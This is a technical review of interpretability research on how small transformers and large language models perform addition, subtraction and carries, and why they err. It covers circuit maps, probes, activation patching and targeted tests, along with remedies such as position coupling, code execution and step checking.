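A borrow can travel through a subtraction just as a carry travels through a sum. In 1000 − 1, the units column has to borrow, but the tens and hundreds columns contain only zeros, so the borrow passes through to the thousands. The same three values apply to each column: it borrows if its upper digit is smaller than its lower one, doesn't borrow if the upper digit is larger, and, if the digits are equal, borrows only if the column to its right does.

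Subtraction is harder because the answer can be negative, and the models write its sign first. For 325 − 456 = −131, a model has to determine that the second number is larger and then subtract the first from it. It can get the sign from the same three values, because a borrow from beyond the leftmost column means the first number is smaller, or it can compare the digits directly. Quirke and colleagues found that some models used one method for some columns and the other for the rest.

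In 14 of the 23 models that learned both operations, the researchers copied the weights of an accurate addition model into the new network before training, then trained it mostly on subtraction. To see how the inherited parts were used afterward, they counted nodes, each of which is one attention head or feed-forward part at one token position. One six-digit model used 96 nodes, 48 of them from the addition model. Of those 48, 42 still helped with addition, 40 with subtractions that have positive answers, and 29 with subtractions that have negative answers.

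Many nodes had therefore come to perform several calculations. At a given column, they appear to calculate the sum of the two digits and their difference in both orders at once. Other heads detect the operation and the sign of the answer, so that later parts of the network can select the right result. Quirke and colleagues found that this selection involves many directions in the network's activations rather than a single switch, although the same final part completes both additions and subtractions.

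The inherited feed-forward weights apparently had to change for the model to subtract reliably. When the researchers reset just the inherited attention heads to their original weights every 100 training steps, one model failed 8 times in a million subtractions. When they also reset the feed-forward weights, another model failed 3,120 times.

The models that learned both addition and subtraction also used a shortcut that could cause errors. If the first number in a subtraction starts with 8 or 9, the answer is likely to be positive, and the models used this to guess the sign after reading just one digit. The guess is sometimes wrong, as in 85 − 92, and the network then has to correct it.

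### Whether the circuit does the work

A procedure can give the right answers without being the one the network uses, so Quirke and colleagues tested which nodes the network relies on by disabling them one at a time and recording which answers went wrong. The first two-layer model they examined used 36 nodes, compared with 21 in the one-layer model. Some nodes mattered for every sum, while others mattered only when a carry had to pass through several columns, as one would expect if they belong to the part of the procedure that resolves these cascades.

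They then used principal component analysis to look for the three carry values. This method finds the directions in which a set of activations varies most. When they plotted the outputs of certain heads along these directions, the sums formed three clusters, depending on whether the column totalled 8 or less, exactly 9, or 10 or more. The clusters show that the heads distinguish the three cases, but like a successful probe, they don't show that later parts of the network use the distinction.

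The models also had the same basic structure. The researchers described each part of the procedure, including which digits it should read and which digit of the answer it should affect, and searched for nodes that matched. They found every part in an initial group of seven accurate addition models, which differed in number length and random seed. The arrangement varied, with some models using two heads to add a column and others one, and some keeping a simple carry calculation that the three-valued carry had made unnecessary. This kind of search finds only what the researchers described, so a network could have other mechanisms as well.

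A stricter test is to keep the proposed circuit and disable everything else. A two-layer network with three heads per layer has eight nodes at each token position. A five-digit sum takes 19 positions, including the sign of the answer, so there are 152 nodes in total. When Quirke and colleagues kept only the 48 nodes in their map, the network retained 94% of its accuracy. With a harsher method of disabling the other nodes, it retained 62%. When they kept random sets of 48 nodes instead, the network retained none of its accuracy.

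The map contains most of what the network needs for addition, but comparing it with random sets is a weak test. If just six nodes are essential, a random set of 48 will include all six less than once in a thousand tries. A more informative test would keep the essential nodes and choose the others at random.

The other 104 nodes may also matter, because a score of 0.94 means losing 6% of answers, while the full network fails at most a few times in a million. And a score of 0.94 on random five-digit sums would not show that the 48 nodes can resolve a long cascade, because a network that could carry through only one 9 would still get 98.6% of those sums right.

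Activation patching tests that part of the procedure more directly. In both 555 + 446 = 1001 and 555 + 444 = 0999, the tens and hundreds columns each total 9, so whether they send a carry depends entirely on the units. A tester can copy the resolved carry of the tens column from the first run into the second, just before the model writes the hundreds digit. If the network uses that value as the procedure requires, only the hundreds digit should change, from 9 to 0, giving 0099. In the models that Quirke and colleagues examined closely, patching the resolved carry had the predicted effect.

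They also patched individual connections, changing what one node passed to another while leaving its other outputs alone. The connections did deliver the carry, but more than one delivered the same information. Ablating a single node can therefore make it seem unimportant, because another node still supplies the carry.

In a further test, the researchers moved the carry signal gradually from "no" to "yes". The part of the network that adds the carry to the column switched its output abruptly from one digit to the next at a threshold. This happened in addition models of five sizes and in a model that had learned both operations. A slight disturbance to the signal should therefore change the digit only if the signal was already near the threshold.

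The small models sort each column into one of three classes, whereas Qwen3-4B seemed to estimate the size of the lower digits in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. An estimate barely separates a sum of 9998 from one of 10002. With three classes, the units column is marked as not carrying in the first sum and as carrying in the second, and the columns that add up to 9 pass that value on.

### Gaps in the explanation

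Quirke and colleagues explain subtraction less completely than addition. In the models that had learned both operations, keeping only the mapped nodes was enough for addition but not for subtraction. The map had missed several heads in the last layer that deliver borrows. When they restored a small group of these heads in a six-digit and an eight-digit model, subtraction recovered. They found these heads only after subtraction had failed, which suggests that maps of other models could have similar gaps.

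The most detailed tests covered four models. The evidence for the other models is mainly their accuracy and the search for matching nodes, which are weaker evidence of how a network calculates.

A correct map of a network's circuit does not prove that the network gets every sum right. The procedure is exact, and a Python version of it made no errors in a million additions, but one of the two-layer, six-digit addition models failed on two sums in a million. A learned circuit can therefore follow an exact procedure closely but occasionally depart from it, perhaps because an activation falls on the wrong side of a threshold or another part of the network interferes.

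Quirke and colleagues called some of their circuits "verified" in 2024, meaning that experiments had confirmed what the circuits do, which is weaker than a mathematical proof. A five-digit sum has only 243 possible patterns of "yes", "no" and "uncertain", so testing every pattern is easy. But each pattern covers about 41 million sums on average, and the network has to identify the right pattern for every sum.

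## Language models and the loss of correct values

Pretrained language models learn arithmetic as a small part of predicting text, and nobody has mapped how any of them does it as completely as the small addition networks have been mapped. Researchers have tested particular stages of the calculation, mostly in open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters that answer without writing out their steps.

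### A carry from one column away

Baeumel and colleagues propose that language models predict a carry from only the next column to the right. That column is usually enough to determine the carry. In 147 + 293, the tens total 13, so the hundreds receive a carry whatever the units add up to, and the answer starts with 4. In 147 + 255, the tens total 9, so the carry depends on the units, which the proposed rule doesn't use. Under this rule, the carry is then random, and the answer starts with the correct 4 half the time and with 3 otherwise.

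The rule also covers sums of more than two numbers. With k numbers, the largest carry that can reach a column is c = ⌊9k/10⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. If the digits of the next column total t, the carry it sends must be one of two values:

⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + c)/10⌋

If the two possible carries are equal, the rule uses that value, and otherwise it picks one at random. With four numbers, c is 3, so the carry is uncertain whenever a column's digits add up to a total ending in 7, 8 or 9. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256, the tens digits total 28, so the rule picks at random between carrying a 2 and carrying a 3.

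| Numbers added | Totals that leave a doubt end in | Rule's accuracy, all totals equally likely | Rule's accuracy, random digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 97.4% | 95% |
| 4 | 7 to 9 | 87.8% | 85% |
| 6 | 5 to 9 | 77.3% | 75% |
| 8 | 3 to 9 | 66.4% | 65% |
| 10 | 1 to 9 | 55.5% | 55% |

Baeumel and colleagues give the figures in the third column. They assume that every total is equally likely, but 9 is the most common total of two random digits, so the last column is the fairer prediction.

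They tested Mistral-7B and two Gemma-2 models, which write one digit per token, on sums of 2 to 11 three-digit numbers. Accuracy on the first digit fell roughly as predicted, then dropped below the prediction at about eight numbers. But the prediction assumes that the model chooses randomly between possible carries. When four numbers are added, the carry from the units column is at least 1 in 93% of cases, so a tens total of 29 nearly always produces a carry of 3. A model that used only one column but always guessed the likelier carry would get about 95% of first digits right, rather than the predicted 85%. The decline therefore can't come from the short lookahead alone. Longer columns of digits are also harder to add, which could produce a similar curve.

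### The case where the tens total 9

Sums of two numbers give a cleaner test. Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 problems for each way a carry can affect the hundreds digit and recorded how often the models got that digit right.

| Case | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units stops at the tens | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
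| Carry starts in the tens | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, units carry | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens total 9, units don't carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

Nearly all the errors occur when the tens total 9, as the rule predicts. But the models do too well on those sums to be ignoring the units. A model that ignored them would add a carry equally often whether the units produced one (fourth row) or not (fifth row), so its accuracies in the two rows would add up to about 100%. The actual totals are 148% for Mistral-7B, 143% for Gemma-2-2B and 174% for Gemma-2-9B, so all three models must get some information from the units. Gemma-2-9B also got 98.8% of first digits right in ordinary sums of two numbers, where a model that never used the units could reach only about 96%.

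Baeumel and colleagues also trained linear probes to predict each digit of the answer from a model's activations just before it wrote the hundreds digit. In the models with single-digit tokens, the probes predicted the hundreds digit accurately and the tens digit less well. Their accuracy on the units digit never exceeded 24%, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers take this as evidence that the models disregard the units. But the hundreds digit depends on whether the units carry, and the same units digit can occur with or without a carry, as in 5 + 7 = 12 and 1 + 1 = 2. A model could represent the carry without representing the digit, so a probe for the carry would be a better test.

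The strongest evidence comes from an intervention in Gemma-2-9B. Earlier work by Baeumel's group had identified feed-forward neurons involved in producing the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced those neurons' activity with their activity on 347 + 482 = 829, where adding the tens produces a carry. In 200 such tests, the probability of the original hundreds digit, here 5, fell by 49.6 percentage points, and the probability of the digit one higher rose by 48.8. The hundreds digit moved to 6 rather than to 8, the hundreds digit of the second sum, so the neurons had passed on a carry rather than a finished digit.

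This shows that the model uses carries that start in the next column, but not whether it also uses carries that start further away. Making the same replacement between 246 + 155 and 246 + 152 would test that, because the two problems differ only in their units digits.

A noisy estimate of the lower digits, as Wen and colleagues proposed for Qwen3-4B, could explain why the models make partial use of the units. In 250 + 140, the lower digits add up to 90, well below the 100 needed for a carry. In 256 + 143, they add up to 99. With the noise that Wen and colleagues fitted, the hundreds digit would be wrong about 2% of the time in the first sum and 42% in the second. A model with a strict one-column lookahead would be equally likely to get either sum wrong, so sorting the existing errors by the total of the units digits could distinguish the two explanations.

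Token size also affects where the difficulty appears. Llama-3 writes three digits per token, and it got at least 99% of the sums in the table right. Six-digit numbers take two tokens, and the first depends on any carry from the second. Llama-3-70B got the last digit of the first token right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% of those with a carry from the neighbouring column, and 48% of those with a carry from one column further away. This decline is consistent with a limited lookahead, but lookahead can't explain all the errors, since the model got 21% of these digits wrong even without a carry.

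### Many rules that each add a little

When the answer is a single token, the model has to produce the whole number in one forward pass. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J do this. The problems had the form "226 − 68 =", with operands up to 300, and covered all four basic operations.

In Llama3-8B, three attention heads copy the first operand, the operation and the second operand to the last position. Feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then determine the answer. Each neuron in these layers responds to certain inputs and, when active, raises the scores of certain output tokens. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance.

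Most of these neurons follow a simple rule, which Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to results with 5 as the middle digit, to results divisible by 8, or to two equal operands. Some respond to only one operand and supply information to later layers. The researchers assigned a neuron to a rule if the rule predicted at least 60% of the problems that activated the neuron most. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons matched at least one rule.

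No single rule identifies the answer, but several together can. The next table uses invented scores for 226 − 68 = 158.

| Rule | Score added to 158 | Score added to 168 | Score added to 157 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Result ends in 8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Result has 5 in the middle | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 4 | 3.5 |

The model answers 158 because that number has the highest total. Suppose that the neuron for a middle 5 responds weakly and adds only 0.3 to 158, while a neuron for results between 160 and 190 responds when it shouldn't and adds 1 to 168. The totals become 4.3 for 158 and 5 for 168, so the model answers 168 without having dropped a borrow at any identifiable step.

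To test whether the rules matter, Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons of one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also disabled neurons from several rules that applied to the same problem, which reduced accuracy far more than disabling the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 25 neurons per layer from applicable rules reduced accuracy almost to zero, even at early training checkpoints.

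These experiments show that the answer depends on neurons with narrow responses, but not how the network calculates the result. A neuron that responds when the result is between 150 and 180 must get information about the result from an earlier part of the network. If an exact algorithm had computed 158, the network would still need neurons to convert that value into a token, and disabling them would also lower accuracy.

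The explanation for errors has less support. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solved with 50 that it got wrong. More heuristic neurons applied to the failed problems on average, so a shortage of rules was not the cause. The neurons' combined contribution to the correct answer was slightly lower on the failed problems, as we would expect if the rules together gave that answer too little support. But when a model gives a wrong answer, the correct one will often have a low score whatever the reason. The comparison also leaves out the support for the answer the model chose, which decides the outcome in the invented example. A direct test would be to disable the neurons that favoured the wrong answer and check whether the model then gives the right one.

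If errors arise this way, they fit the operand account, since the same operands always activate the same neurons. But sorting the errors by carries might reveal no pattern. Plotting them on a grid with one operand along each side would be more likely to reveal one, because an unreliable rule would show up as a band or a patch.

### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reach a very different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models represent a number a largely through nine values:

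a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair traces a circle, returning to its starting point every T numbers. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the representation a generalized helix.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles. On the circle with a period of 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so in the sum 36 + 59, the number 36 lies at 216 degrees and 59 at 324. These add up to 540 degrees, a full turn plus 180 degrees, which gives a last digit of 5. On the circle with a period of 100, each unit is 3.6 degrees, and the two angles add up to 342 degrees, which gives 95. The straight part of the helix distinguishes 95 from 195.

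Neighbouring numbers lie close together on the large-period circle, so a small disturbance could change 95 into 94 or 96. The circle with period 10 separates them much more clearly, so a model that combines both can tolerate some noise in each. If it got the last digit right but the overall size wrong, its answer could be off by 10. A lost carry can have the same effect, but only when the units are close to carrying. An answer of 83 to 31 + 42 would suggest an error in overall size, because the units total only 3.

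To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activation for the first number in a sum with a fitted helix for another number. At the best layer in GPT-J, this raised the score of the new correct answer by 7.21 on average. Copying the other number's complete activation raised it by 8.34, so the helix's nine values accounted for about 86% of the effect. For multiplication by 1.5, the helix accounted for about 66%.

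In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into the answer. The researchers could not isolate the operation that turns two helices into one. They suspect it uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b). They also acknowledge that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

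The two descriptions of GPT-J could both be right. A neuron that reads the circle with a period of 10 responds to all results with the same last digit, which Nikankin and colleagues would classify as a rule about last digits. A neuron that reads the straight part could look like it follows a rule about a range of results. The rules may therefore be the way later layers read a shared representation of the sum. The disagreement depends on how the model combines the angles of the two numbers, a step nobody has isolated. "Algorithm" is the better description if one operation combines the angles for every pair, and "collection of heuristics" is better if different neurons handle different groups of operands.

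Both studies also explain success better than failure, because their interventions mostly used problems the models had solved. This leaves out many of the problems given to GPT-J, which got 80.5% of sums right when the numbers were below 100 and the prompt included instructions, but only 23% when the numbers went up to 300 and there were no instructions.

Anthropic found two paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for addition, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. Their roles resemble those of the slow and fast circles, though this doesn't establish that Claude uses rotations. The resemblance suggests that an error in such a model could come from the rough path even when the last digit is right.

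### A correct value that doesn't reach the answer

A model may also contain the right value and write a different one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of counting the r's in "strawberry". When the model wrote out a long count, its steps were right but its final answer was 6 or 8 instead of 3.

The main experiments test recall and involve no arithmetic. A prompt assigns the word "apple" to KEY1 and "banana" to KEY2, with filler text after each, and then asks for KEY1. The filler repeats the competing word 12 times. In a harder version, the prompt gives the same key several values in turn and asks for the first. The answer is one of about 50 words, so a random guess would be right about 2% of the time.

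Karim and colleagues distinguish replies that name the wrong word from replies that name none of the possible words. For the first kind, they trained a linear probe to read the correct word from the final layer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Task | Filler tokens | Model's accuracy | Probe's accuracy when the model named a wrong word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20% | 74% |
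| Two keys | 512 | 0% | 39% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 7% | 35% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0% | 12% |

With two keys and 256 filler tokens, the activations clearly contained information about the right word in most of these failures. With more filler, the probe did much worse, so the information itself may fade at longer distances.

Decoding "apple" does not show that the model had identified it as the answer. A probe learns its own weights from labelled examples, so it can combine information in ways that no part of the network does. The final activations might encode both "apple" and "banana", because both words were in the prompt. The competing word is always the one the filler repeats, so a probe could learn to choose the other and score well even if the network had no tendency to treat "apple" as the value of KEY1. Probing the same activations for "banana" would help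 rule this out. A more direct test is to strengthen the probe's direction for "apple" and see whether the model answers correctly.

Karim and colleagues express the gap as a ratio of mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another:

η = I(V; Y) / I(V; H)

V is the correct word, Y is the model's preferred word and H is its internal state. A value near 0 means that the state contains information that the output doesn't reflect. The model's accuracy with two keys and 256 filler tokens implies that the mutual information I(V; Y) is at least 0.45 nats (a unit of information), and the corresponding figure for the probe is 2.32. The comparison suggests that the output uses little information, but proving this would require a maximum for I(V; Y), and 0.45 is a minimum.

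Karim and colleagues also copied activations from successful runs with random filler into failing runs. In the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B, copying the attention output of layer 33 restored 18% of the lost preference for the correct word, while copying the feed-forward output of layer 35 reduced that preference further. They conclude that late feed-forward layers corrupt the answer. But the result doesn't identify layer 35 as the cause of the failure, because replacing the failing run's feed-forward output with the successful run's lowered the preference for the correct word. The failing run's own output must therefore have favoured that word more.

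With two keys and 1,024 filler tokens, restating the correct assignment every 128 tokens raised Qwen2.5-3B's score from 0 to 399 out of 400. This remedy is useful, but it puts a new copy of the word near the question, so it would work just as well if the model had lost the original completely.

The share of wrong-word errors also depended on the filler. When Karim and colleagues replaced filler containing the competing word with a single repeated token, 79% of the errors with two keys and 256 filler tokens were replies outside the list of possible words. Such a reply is a different failure from confusing two values, and probing for the right value may not explain it.

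### Reading values during written arithmetic

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used probes on models solving arithmetic problems with written steps. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The model first writes that B is 5, then substitutes it and writes that A is 6. All the values are single digits, and the models solved nearly every problem.

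Before Qwen2.5-7B started writing, probes could read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A only 17.9%. Both became almost perfectly readable as the model wrote its steps, usually just before each value appeared in the text. Replacing activations within the written steps could change the final answer, but replacing those from the original problem could not. At least in this task, the model used its written steps to reach the answer rather than just describing one it had already found.

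In the rare cases where Llama3.2-3B wrote a wrong value for B, the probe had often read the correct value at an earlier token. These failures are closer to a lost result in arithmetic than the recall experiments are, but Kudo and colleagues could not explain them. The probe may also have read a tentative value that the model would have revised anyway. Copying the earlier activation into the later position would show whether it was enough to produce the right answer.

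A tester could use a probe of this kind to detect errors by checking any step where the value it reads differs from the value the model writes. But real errors are rare, so many of the flagged steps could be correct. The best probes for Llama3.2-3B were 93% to 95% accurate. Suppose a probe is right 95% of the time and the model, independently, gets 99% of steps right. In 1,000 steps, the detector would flag about 10 real errors and 50 correct steps, so about five in six alarms would be false.

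The assumption of independence may also be too optimistic, since whatever causes the model's error could also mislead the probe. A tester should therefore measure the probe's accuracy on the steps the model gets wrong. Karim and colleagues did this for recall and found accuracies ranging from 12% to 74%.

### One flawed method or several rough ones

If language models followed a single flawed algorithm, they should fail wherever the algorithm fails and succeed elsewhere. The one-column rule is the clearest candidate, and it correctly predicts which sums are hard, but the models solve too many of those sums to be following it consistently. Quirke and colleagues' small networks came much closer to following a single algorithm, both when they missed long carries and when they learned the exact three-valued method.

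A noisy method fits the results for single-digit tokens better. It explains why errors cluster where the lower digits are close to a carry, and why the models still do better than chance there. It is also consistent with Bie and colleagues' finding that errors within close carries look largely random.

However, the noise need not be random inside the network. If many neurons each add a little to the competing answers, the totals will sometimes be nearly equal, and small differences between operands will determine which one the network outputs. A tester who knows only the digits would see this as noise. "A noisy algorithm" and "no single algorithm" may therefore describe the same network, the first based on its outputs and the second on its neurons.

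Llama-3's results also suggest that a model may not use the same method throughout a sum. It adds three-digit numbers almost perfectly within one token but has trouble with carries between tokens, so a fault at one position in an answer may be absent at the next. Failed readout could cause other errors, but so far the only evidence for it in arithmetic is a few mistakes by a small model. Most of these models date from 2021 to 2024. Newer models that write out long calculations depend more on copying values from one step to the next, so it is more useful to test whether they lose those values.

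## Testing and improving a learned procedure

Most people who rely on a model can't examine its activations and have to judge it by its answers, but a test of those answers can easily miss a serious fault. *Shattered Compositionality* describes a small transformer that learned to sort four random numbers from 0 to 9999. It soon solved new random problems perfectly. But when the four numbers all had different lengths, such as 15, 4, 5303 and 920, its accuracy stayed below 10% throughout training. Nine in ten numbers in that range have four digits, so only about one random problem in 57,000 contains all four lengths.

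### What a test without failures establishes

If a model fails on each problem with probability e, the chance that it passes N independent problems without a failure is (1 − e)ᴺ. The upper limit on e at 95% confidence is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. For large N the limit is about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. Zero failures in a million random sums therefore put the failure rate on random sums below about 3 in a million. (The figure of 3.7 in the previous discussion of small networks comes from a two-sided interval.)

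This limit covers only sums drawn in the same way. The units column has a 45% chance of producing a carry, and each later column has a 10% chance of totalling 9, which passes the carry on. The probability that a carry starts in the units column and passes through the next six is therefore 0.45 × 10⁻⁶. A million random sums contain 0.45 such cascades on average, and 64% of tests of that size contain none, so a network that got every such sum wrong would still usually pass.

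A tester would need about 670 million random sums to collect 300 of these cascades, but can write 300 directly in a moment. If the model solves them all, its failure rate on such cascades is below about 1%.

The two results measure different things. A model's overall failure rate is the average of its failure rates on each class of problem, weighted by how common the class is. Failing on all of these cascades adds only 0.45 errors per million random sums. These errors are negligible if the numbers are random, but not if people often ask for sums like 9999999 + 1.

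### Building targeted tests

To build a cascade, a tester picks two digits that sum to at least 10 for the starting column, picks pairs that sum to 9 for the columns the carry must cross, and fills the rest at random. A ten-digit sum has 45 combinations of starting column and length. Three hundred examples of each combination make 13,500 problems, far fewer than a random test needs.

Each cascade should have a partner problem that differs only in the starting column, where the partner's digits sum to less than 10. For example, the partner of 555 + 446 could be 555 + 444. A model that always carries through consecutive columns that sum to 9 would solve every cascade but fail every partner.

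*Shattered Compositionality* tested small addition models on three constructed sets of problems. In the hard-carry set, every column produces the largest possible carry, as in 999 + 999. The correlated-operand set uses numbers that differ only in their last digit, such as 314, 316, 311 and 319. In the edge-result set, the sum lies within 2 of a multiple of 1,000. Separate models added two, three or four numbers of up to three digits, and each solved more than 97% of ordinary problems.

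| Test set | Two numbers | Three numbers | Four numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard carry | 99.99% | 99.48% | 95.17% |
| Correlated operands | 99.98% | 99.15% | 97.07% |
| Edge results | 98.03% | 97.22% | 95.25% |

With two numbers, errors were rare in the hard-carry set but not in the edge-result set. This may be because the hard-carry set is easier than its name suggests. If all qualifying sums are equally likely, about 70% of them carry in every column without needing an incoming carry, so each of those carries depends on a single column. In sums near 1,000, most columns total 9, so whether they carry depends on digits further right. These results are further evidence that closeness to the boundary matters more than the number of carries.

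Only about one random sum of two numbers in 200 lies that close to 1,000. If the model fails on 2% of those, it fails on about one random sum in 10,000, which a small random test would miss.

The fall in accuracy from two numbers to four is harder to interpret. The hard-carry condition holds for 13% of random sums of two numbers but only about one in 9,400 sums of four, because nearly all the digits have to be large. The four-number set therefore tests rare inputs as well as carries. The paper reports ordinary accuracy only as above 97%, so the size of any drop is uncertain. By default, the software sampled each digit instead of taking the most probable one, which could have added a few errors.

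Two sorting tests in the same paper isolate its cause better. In one, the model had to sort four numbers, including 6589 and 6682. The hundreds digits make 6589 the smaller number, but it has the larger units digit. In the other test, with numbers such as 6582 and 6689, the smaller number has the smaller digit in both places. The model swapped or repeated parts of the two numbers in 6.6% of problems where the digits conflicted and 3.6% of problems where they agreed. Since the tests differ only in whether the digits agree, the conflict probably caused the difference.

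Word problems can be tested the same way. The researchers took 50 school mathematics questions and added one to six clauses, each of which contributed another number to the sum. All ten open language models they tested became less accurate with more clauses. A common mistake was to leave out a number or count it twice, which a test of bare sums might never reveal.

### The order in which skills appear

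The main finding of *Shattered Compositionality* is that, during training on addition, transformers learned the leading digit of the answer first and the units digit last, whereas people learn from the units column upwards. The transformers learned in this order whether they wrote the answer forwards or backwards. In multiplication by a single digit, they learned from both ends towards the middle.

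According to the paper, this happens because training picks up the easiest correlations first. A large leading digit in one of the numbers makes a large sum more likely, so it gives some information about the first digit of the answer. No single digit gives any information about the units digit of the answer, because the other numbers make all ten values equally likely. A lower column becomes easier to learn once the model represents the carry that leaves it, because knowing that carry narrows down the column's total. Each digit in the column then gives some information about the answer digit in that column.

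To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit in the training answers with a random one. The model then did no better than guessing on any of the lower digits. The result was the same when they left the answers correct but ignored the model's errors on the thousands digit during training. Learning the lower digits therefore seems to depend on learning the highest one.

Larger networks of up to 100 million parameters and a pretrained model with a billion parameters also learned in the same order. Including worked steps in the training data changed the course of learning but did not produce the schoolbook order. One format rewrote the sum by place value, as in 100(8 + 8 + 2 + 3) + 10(1 + 5 + 3 + 1) + 1(1 + 6 + 9 + 3).

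A model that learns the digits in an unusual order can still become accurate, as the addition models did. Partway through training, though, it can get the first digits right while guessing the last, so a tester should record the error rate for each digit separately.

The result also shows that a remedy may not carry over to a similar task. Writing digits in reverse helped the small models in *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* add two numbers. In this study, models adding four numbers learned faster when they wrote the answer in the usual order.

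### Matching the remedy to the failure

A remedy helps only if it addresses the kind of error the model makes.

| Failure | Remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Digits from the wrong columns | Tag each digit with its place | Carries |
| Inputs longer than those in training | Position coupling | Tasks without a known alignment |
| Too much to work out in one pass | Written steps | Slips, skipped steps, miscopied values |
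| Occasional slips | Checking or voting | Errors that recur on every attempt |
| Unreliable arithmetic of any kind | Code execution | Skipped tool calls, miscopied results |

Two other remedies, discussed earlier, are adding more examples with long carries to the training data, as Quirke and colleagues did, and having the model reason afresh at each turn, which seemed to protect some models from their own earlier mistakes.

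Raju and Netrapalli designed their tagging method for multiplication. The prompt tells the model to turn each number into a polynomial, multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. For 7869 × 34, the model would write

(7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9)(3x + 4) = 21x⁴ + 52x³ + 50x² + 51x + 36

Setting x to 10 gives 267,546. The power of x shows which partial products belong together, so the model doesn't have to count to find a digit's place. The model does all the carrying at the end. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

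The comparison doesn't show that the tags caused the improvement, because the polynomial method also changes the order of the calculation. A tester could separate the two effects by asking for the same method with plain lists of coefficients.

Position coupling changes the position numbers in the network's input instead of changing the prompt. A transformer normally numbers its tokens in order, so a sum longer than those in training contains position numbers that did not appear in training. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) gave the same number to all digits of the same place value, in both operands and in the answer. In 48365 + 21637 = 70002, the leading digits 4, 2 and 7 share one number. During training, the numbering starts at a random point, so training also covers the high numbers that longer sums need.

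A one-layer network trained this way on sums of up to 30 digits could add numbers of 200 digits. One layer is enough because the model writes the units first and can recover each carry from what it has written. If a column's digits total 9 and the model wrote a 0 there, the column must have received a carry and passed one to the next column. The method works only if the designer knows which tokens belong together. This is easy in addition, where the digits line up in columns, but a problem described in ordinary prose has no such columns.

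Writing out intermediate steps leaves less computation for each forward pass, but it also gives the model more text to copy and more chances to lose track of where it is in the procedure. GPT-3 trained on worked multiplications still failed on larger ones, so a model that writes its steps needs to be tested separately at every problem length that matters.

A model that runs code doesn't have to do the arithmetic itself. In the tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro usually wrote a short Python script when it had the option, and it was the only system whose accuracy didn't drop significantly as the numbers grew. Its remaining errors came from answers where it didn't run code or copied the result incorrectly.

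Researchers can measure how often a model calls the tool and how often it copies the result correctly. If the model calls the tool in a share u of problems, copies the result correctly with probability k, and succeeds without the tool with probability a, its accuracy is uk + (1 − u)a. With invented values of u = 98%, k = 99.5% and a = 40%, its accuracy is 98.3%. Software that inserts the program's output directly into the answer would remove the copying errors, but it wouldn't help if the model typed an operand incorrectly into the program.

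### Checking each step

Checking can correct mistakes, but it can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Let p be the step accuracy before checking. The check catches a share c of wrong steps, and the model repairs a share r of those. The check also flags a share f of correct steps by mistake, and the model spoils a share b of these when it revises them. Step accuracy after checking is then

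p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

If p is 0.99, c is 0.8, r is 0.9, f is 0.02 and b is 0.1, then p′ is 0.9952. If steps are independent, the chance of completing 100 of them without a mistake rises from 37% to 62%.

The same check would harm a more accurate model, because it has fewer mistakes to catch and more correct steps to spoil.

| Step accuracy | After checking | 100 steps without checking | 100 steps with checking |
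|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97.0% | 0.003% | 5% |
| 99% | 99.5% | 37% | 62% |
| 99.9% | 99.8% | 90% | 80% |

With these values, checking stops helping once step accuracy exceeds about 99.7%. A tester should therefore measure false alarms on correct steps as carefully as missed errors.

The value of c also has to be measured on the model's real mistakes. If the model checks a step by repeating the same faulty method, it may approve the same wrong result. If c were only 0.2 in the first example, the success rate over 100 steps would be 36%, slightly lower than with no check.

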